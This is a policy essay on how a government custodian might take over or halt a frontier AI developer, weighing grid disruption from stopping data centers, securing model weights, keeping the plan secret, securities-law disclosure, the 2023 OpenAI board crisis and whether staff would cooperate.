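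At about 7:55 a.m. on July 22, 2026, data centers in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts from the public grid, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. The data centers had switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, according to PJM (2026), which runs the largest US grid. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history.

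Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as people use at each moment. When a large user disconnects, the plants briefly produce too much, and the grid's voltage and frequency rise. If they rise too far, other equipment may disconnect to protect itself, which makes the imbalance worse. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that sensors recorded the July disturbance from Washington to Chicago.

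Operators at PJM and the Virginia utility Dominion had to act quickly, but they kept the system stable. But according to PJM's account of a September meeting, David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called this way of operating "unsustainable" because it was the third such event in two years (PJM (2026)).

The data centers in Virginia kept their computers running on generators, so customers may have noticed nothing. A custodian that cut the power to a site would cause a similar shock to the grid and also shut down the service. Stopping all the software at once could also disturb the grid, because thousands of chips would go idle within seconds.

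Suppose a training site uses 1 gigawatt, and its demand falls by 600 megawatts when the chips go idle. After calling the grid operator, the custodian could stop the work in ten blocks of 60 megawatts, five minutes apart, and finish in 45 minutes. The delay need not put the weights at risk, because engineers can block outgoing transfers before they reduce the power.

One site of this size is a much smaller load than the one the grid lost and survived in July. The danger is greater if a government stops several sites in the same region at once. Some of Anthropic's planned data centers will have their own gas-fired generators, according to Global Data Center Hub, so a sudden stop there might mainly affect the site's own equipment.

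Regulators are working on the general problem of sudden changes in large users' demand for power. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the US transmission system, said it was concerned that PJM's rules don't limit how quickly that demand can rise or fall. In July it ordered NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, to produce mandatory ones for data centers (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

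PJM's proposal would require data centers to stay connected during ordinary disturbances, which should prevent accidents like the one in July. To shut down data centers deliberately, a custodian would still need a plan for each large site, agreed with the grid operator in advance.

### Which assets a government could actually control

jhallard, the former lab engineer, thinks physical assets are the most familiar target, since governments have long experience of directing factories and materials. A government could take over an operating data center and give it to another lab within weeks, if that lab were able to use it. Redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years. These estimates concern putting the equipment to work for someone else. Switching it off would be far quicker.

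Digital assets, such as weights, training data and code, can move faster than machines. But jhallard notes that they leak easily and may not fit another lab's systems. A competitor knows how to use more chips but may struggle with training methods designed for a different kind of model. Researchers also hold much of the most valuable knowledge in their heads, and a custodian cannot seize it.

A government can replace the chief executive more easily than the people who do the technical work. jhallard expects control to become easier as AI takes over more of the research, because a company that depends on 15 executives is easier to control than one that depends on 200 researchers. But that change might also make the custodian's first night harder, because AI agents with access to the company's systems would do more of the work and fewer people could explain what those agents were doing.

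The Cairo Review argues for focusing on who has custody of a model, who can use it and who decides on its release, rather than on ownership. It considers a direct takeover hard to carry out quickly, partly because developers have many contracts for computing, chips and energy. It also suggests that cloud companies could become something like regulators, since developers need them to train and run their models.

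The Fable 5 shutdown supports this view on access. The government changed who could use the model in one evening, without owning shares in Anthropic or entering its buildings. However, controlling access did not give the government custody of the model. Officials could confirm from outside that customers had lost Fable 5, but they still had to rely on Anthropic and its suppliers to know where the weights were and who could copy them.

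## Secrecy and staff cooperation at an AI developer

The FDIC hides a closing mainly from depositors, and the bank's directors usually know it is coming. A government that wanted to take over an unwilling AI developer would have to hide its plans from the directors too, because they could use a warning to resist. After taking control, the government would need help from many of the people it had surprised.

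### Willing and unwilling developers

A developer might ask for a takeover if it discovered that a foreign intelligence service was inside its network and copying files. Its board could consent to a custodian, as a bank's board can, and spend two days preparing with the government. Executives could supply a list of computers and accounts, call in the right engineers and explain the takeover to the staff themselves. They would still have to keep the plan from the intruders, the press and investors.

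An unwilling developer could ask a judge for an injunction within hours. It could also appeal to the public, move its model weights abroad, or release a new model early so that customers came to depend on it. It could even publish the weights for anyone to download, and seizing its own copy would then achieve little.

Most boards would probably fight a takeover with lawyers and publicity, because publishing the weights would destroy much of the company's value and sending them abroad to evade a lawful order could be a crime. The custodian still has to plan for publication or transfer abroad, because it could not undo either. A single employee with enough access could also copy a model without asking the board.

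A company's public statements are a poor guide to how it would react. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process, but that the government's order did not meet that standard.

The government could ask for cooperation first, but that would warn the developer. Before the Fable 5 order, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios. At 1 p.m. Eastern time they phoned with a 90-minute deadline. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., so Anthropic had 4 hours and 21 minutes of warning, enough time to make many copies of a large model over a fast connection.

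The delay did little harm in that case because the government wanted to restrict customers' access, not to secure the weights. A custodian trying to secure the weights should ask for cooperation only after the cloud companies have blocked large transfers.

### How many people would have to know

The table lists the people a custodian might have to tell before taking over a developer that uses four cloud companies. The numbers are invented, but 100 specialists is not excessive, since the FDIC sent about 80 people to close one small bank.

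| Who | People | Why they need to know | Latest practical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials at several agencies | 60 | Make the decision and prepare the legal case | A week or more ahead |
| A judge and court staff | 5 | Approve a sealed warrant or a receiver | The day before |
| Cloud companies | 20 | Block transfers and recognize the custodian as the customer | Hours ahead |
| Technical specialists | 100 | Take over accounts, networks and sites | The day before |
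| Foreign governments | 15 | Allow entry to data centers abroad | Possibly after the takeover |

If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the plan in any week, and all 200 know for a week, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 percent. If only the 60 officials know for the whole week and the others learn on the last day, the chance falls to about 33 percent. Both figures depend on people leaking independently, which is doubtful, but they show how much secrecy the government gains by telling most people late. But specialists who learn on Thursday have almost no time to study the company's systems.

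Officials can sometimes plan without the company noticing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no hint that the government saw the model's export as a threat.

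The cloud companies are harder to predict. Amazon reported the flaw in Fable 5 even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but another investor might warn the developer instead. The custodian could reduce the risk of a warning by giving each cloud company a sealed instruction to open and carry out at a set time, so that the company doesn't learn which customer is involved until then.

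The custodian can often wait until the news is public to approach foreign governments, because it needs their permission only to inspect a building.

### What leaked in 2026

In 2026, the US government has tried to keep at least two dealings with AI developers private. One became public within hours, while the other stayed secret for months.

The Commerce Department can tell a company in an unpublished letter that it needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this power as the likely basis for the Fable 5 order. But Axios reported the letter the same evening, Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg News obtained a copy. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

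Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. In late June the government let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. A senior official quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company's unwillingness to address the problem had damaged trust.

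The other secret concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on math that could help break encryption. These talks began in the summer, and the government then asked the companies to pause the work.

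Anthropic's cryptography research had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and Google stopped most of its own in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. The first leak came on November 30, when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had requested the pauses.

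The timing suggests that the secret became much harder to keep once managers had to instruct ordinary researchers. A custodian would face the same problem much sooner, because it has to instruct hundreds of people on the first night.

The companies have not confirmed the request. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that both had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and had restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters' sources said that all three had. By December 7 the NSA was considering stricter rules, including requiring security clearances for sensitive work and letting the agency see any important results first.

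Cooperation is probably the main reason this stayed secret so much longer than the Fable 5 order did. The companies had their own reasons to keep quiet, since publicity could have helped attackers. Stopping a research project is also easier to hide, because customers don't notice it. VandeHei reported that the administration had also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models with little public attention.

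A hostile takeover would be much more like the Fable 5 order. The company would object and its employees would notice at once, so the government could realistically hope to keep the takeover secret only until its own staff had secured the weights.

### When the developer's shares are publicly traded

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so a plan to take over the company could now leak through the stock market. OpenAI is not publicly traded yet, but it filed confidentially in June for a possible 2027 listing, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026).

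US securities law does not generally require a company to announce that the government might take it over, unless silence would make its other statements misleading. Once a receiver or similar officer has taken charge of substantially all of a listed company's business, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K rules give the company four business days to disclose it. For a takeover on a Friday evening, the deadline would be the following Thursday. Stock exchanges generally expect important news sooner, and can suspend trading until it is out.

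Another SEC rule keeps classified information out of public filings. The government could use it to withhold some details, such as how it learned of a theft, but it could hardly hide that thousands of employees were under new management.

These duties also affect a developer that cooperates. Executives who know about the plan cannot legally trade the company's shares, and the company cannot sell new shares without telling the buyers about it. If the company abruptly canceled a share sale, investors would ask why.

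Anyone who heard about the plan could profit by betting against the company's shares. If the takeover reduced the share price by 15 percent, a $10 million bet would gain about $1.5 million. Insider trading law also covers government officials, but investigators usually catch offenders after the trade. By then, the unusual trading might already have alerted the company or a journalist.

Keeping a developer private does not remove this risk, because its suppliers are publicly traded. On December 4, 2026, a report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing pushed down the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, by 7.5 percent before the market opened, and Nvidia's by 4 percent, according to Ghosts in the Machine.

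A Friday evening takeover has some of the advantages of a Friday bank closing. Regular US stock trading stops at 4 p.m. and resumes at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, so investors have more than 65 hours to absorb the news. Some trading continues on Friday evening, so the exchange would need to suspend the shares when the custodian arrives. Suspending them half an hour earlier could warn the company.

### How OpenAI's board lost control in five days

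In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it reversed the decision in less than five days because the staff and the main investor sided with Altman. The episode is probably the best test so far of how formal control of a leading AI developer differs from practical control.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
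|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | Four directors dismiss Altman on a video call at noon in California and announce it about half an hour later. They also remove Greg Brockman as chairman, who resigns that evening |
| Saturday, November 18 | Investors and executives press the board to bring Altman back |
| Sunday, November 19 | Talks fail, and the board makes Emmett Shear interim chief executive in place of Mira Murati, whom it appointed on Friday |
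| Monday, November 20 | Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs, and more than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to follow them |
| Wednesday, November 22 | Shortly after midnight in New York, OpenAI announces an agreement to bring Altman back under a new board |

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal and found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal.

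The directors managed to keep their plan secret. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that they had told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything possible to stop them. Murati found out the night before the announcement, and Microsoft just before it.

But the secrecy left the board badly prepared for Friday afternoon. It had not won over the senior staff or Microsoft, and it said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It also had no permanent successor. Reuters reported that the board approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about taking the job and merging the two companies, but only after it had dismissed Altman. The FDIC, by contrast, tries to get a buyer's signature before it closes a bank.

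In their letter, employees demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. About 500 had signed by Monday morning, and more than 90 percent of the staff eventually did. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.

Microsoft made the threat believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and the letter said that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. The staff had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

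Few people had resigned when the board gave in. Brockman and three senior researchers quit on the first evening. We cannot know how many of the 700 employees who threatened to leave would have done so, but the board could not risk finding out, because it wanted OpenAI to keep developing AI.

A government would start from a stronger position than the board did. The board could not order cloud companies to freeze accounts, put guards on the doors or ask a court to punish anyone who removed files. Microsoft was free to work against it. A government could also show the employees evidence of an emergency, such as a theft of model weights, whereas the board never gave them a convincing explanation.

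The board also had a different purpose from a custodian sent to shut the company down. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission," but they appointed new chief executives and tried to keep the company going. A mass resignation would therefore have defeated them, though it would have been a much smaller problem for such a custodian.

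### Whether the staff would help

In jhallard's invented scenario of a government forcing its way into Anthropic, the employees slow down before anyone leaves, partly without realizing it. They stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, so a model the government ordered takes twice as long. Then three or four important people leave within a month. Many senior researchers are already rich, and California generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

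This is a thought experiment, but the reaction of OpenAI's staff to pressure from the company's own board makes it believable. The cryptography pause is milder evidence. It frustrated researchers, according to Geo News, although it left their jobs and managers in place.

A staff slowdown matters much less if the government wants to halt the work, because engineers who refuse to come in aren't training the next model. Researchers who leave could continue the work at a competitor, but they would need computers, code and time, so this is mostly a problem for later weeks. Microsoft might have given OpenAI's researchers a faster start than most competitors could, because it already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology.

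The custodian would still need a few employees in the first days, even to stop everything safely. Suppose it has to secure six systems, two engineers understand each one, and each engineer independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing to help. The chance of finding at least one willing engineer for every system is about 57 percent. With three engineers per system, it rises to 85 percent. A regular inspector could therefore help a lot by requiring developers to train a third engineer for each system.

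Those figures are based on the assumption that engineers decide independently. At OpenAI, employees signed a joint letter, and each signature made it easier for the next person to sign. If a respected engineer refuses on Friday night, the rest of the team may refuse too. The custodian should probably speak to the most trusted technical staff before addressing the whole company.

Pay would probably be a weaker incentive than at a failed bank, because a leading AI researcher could have several job offers by Saturday morning. US courts can order an employee to hand over a password and can punish sabotage, but they generally will not force people to keep working for an employer.

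Staff cooperation may depend more on what the custodian asks them to do than on pay. OpenAI's employees kept ChatGPT running throughout the dispute, and on Tuesday they released its voice feature to all free users. Engineers who are furious with the new management may still want to protect customers. A custodian could therefore ask them only to keep existing services working and stop anyone from copying the weights, and promise not to make them build anything new.

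The custodian also has to avoid excluding the people it needs. The Fable 5 order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the NSA's possible clearance rules could prevent some foreign cryptographers from seeing their own work. If the only engineer who understands the training schedule is a Canadian citizen, the custodian needs to get permission before it arrives on Friday for that engineer to keep working.
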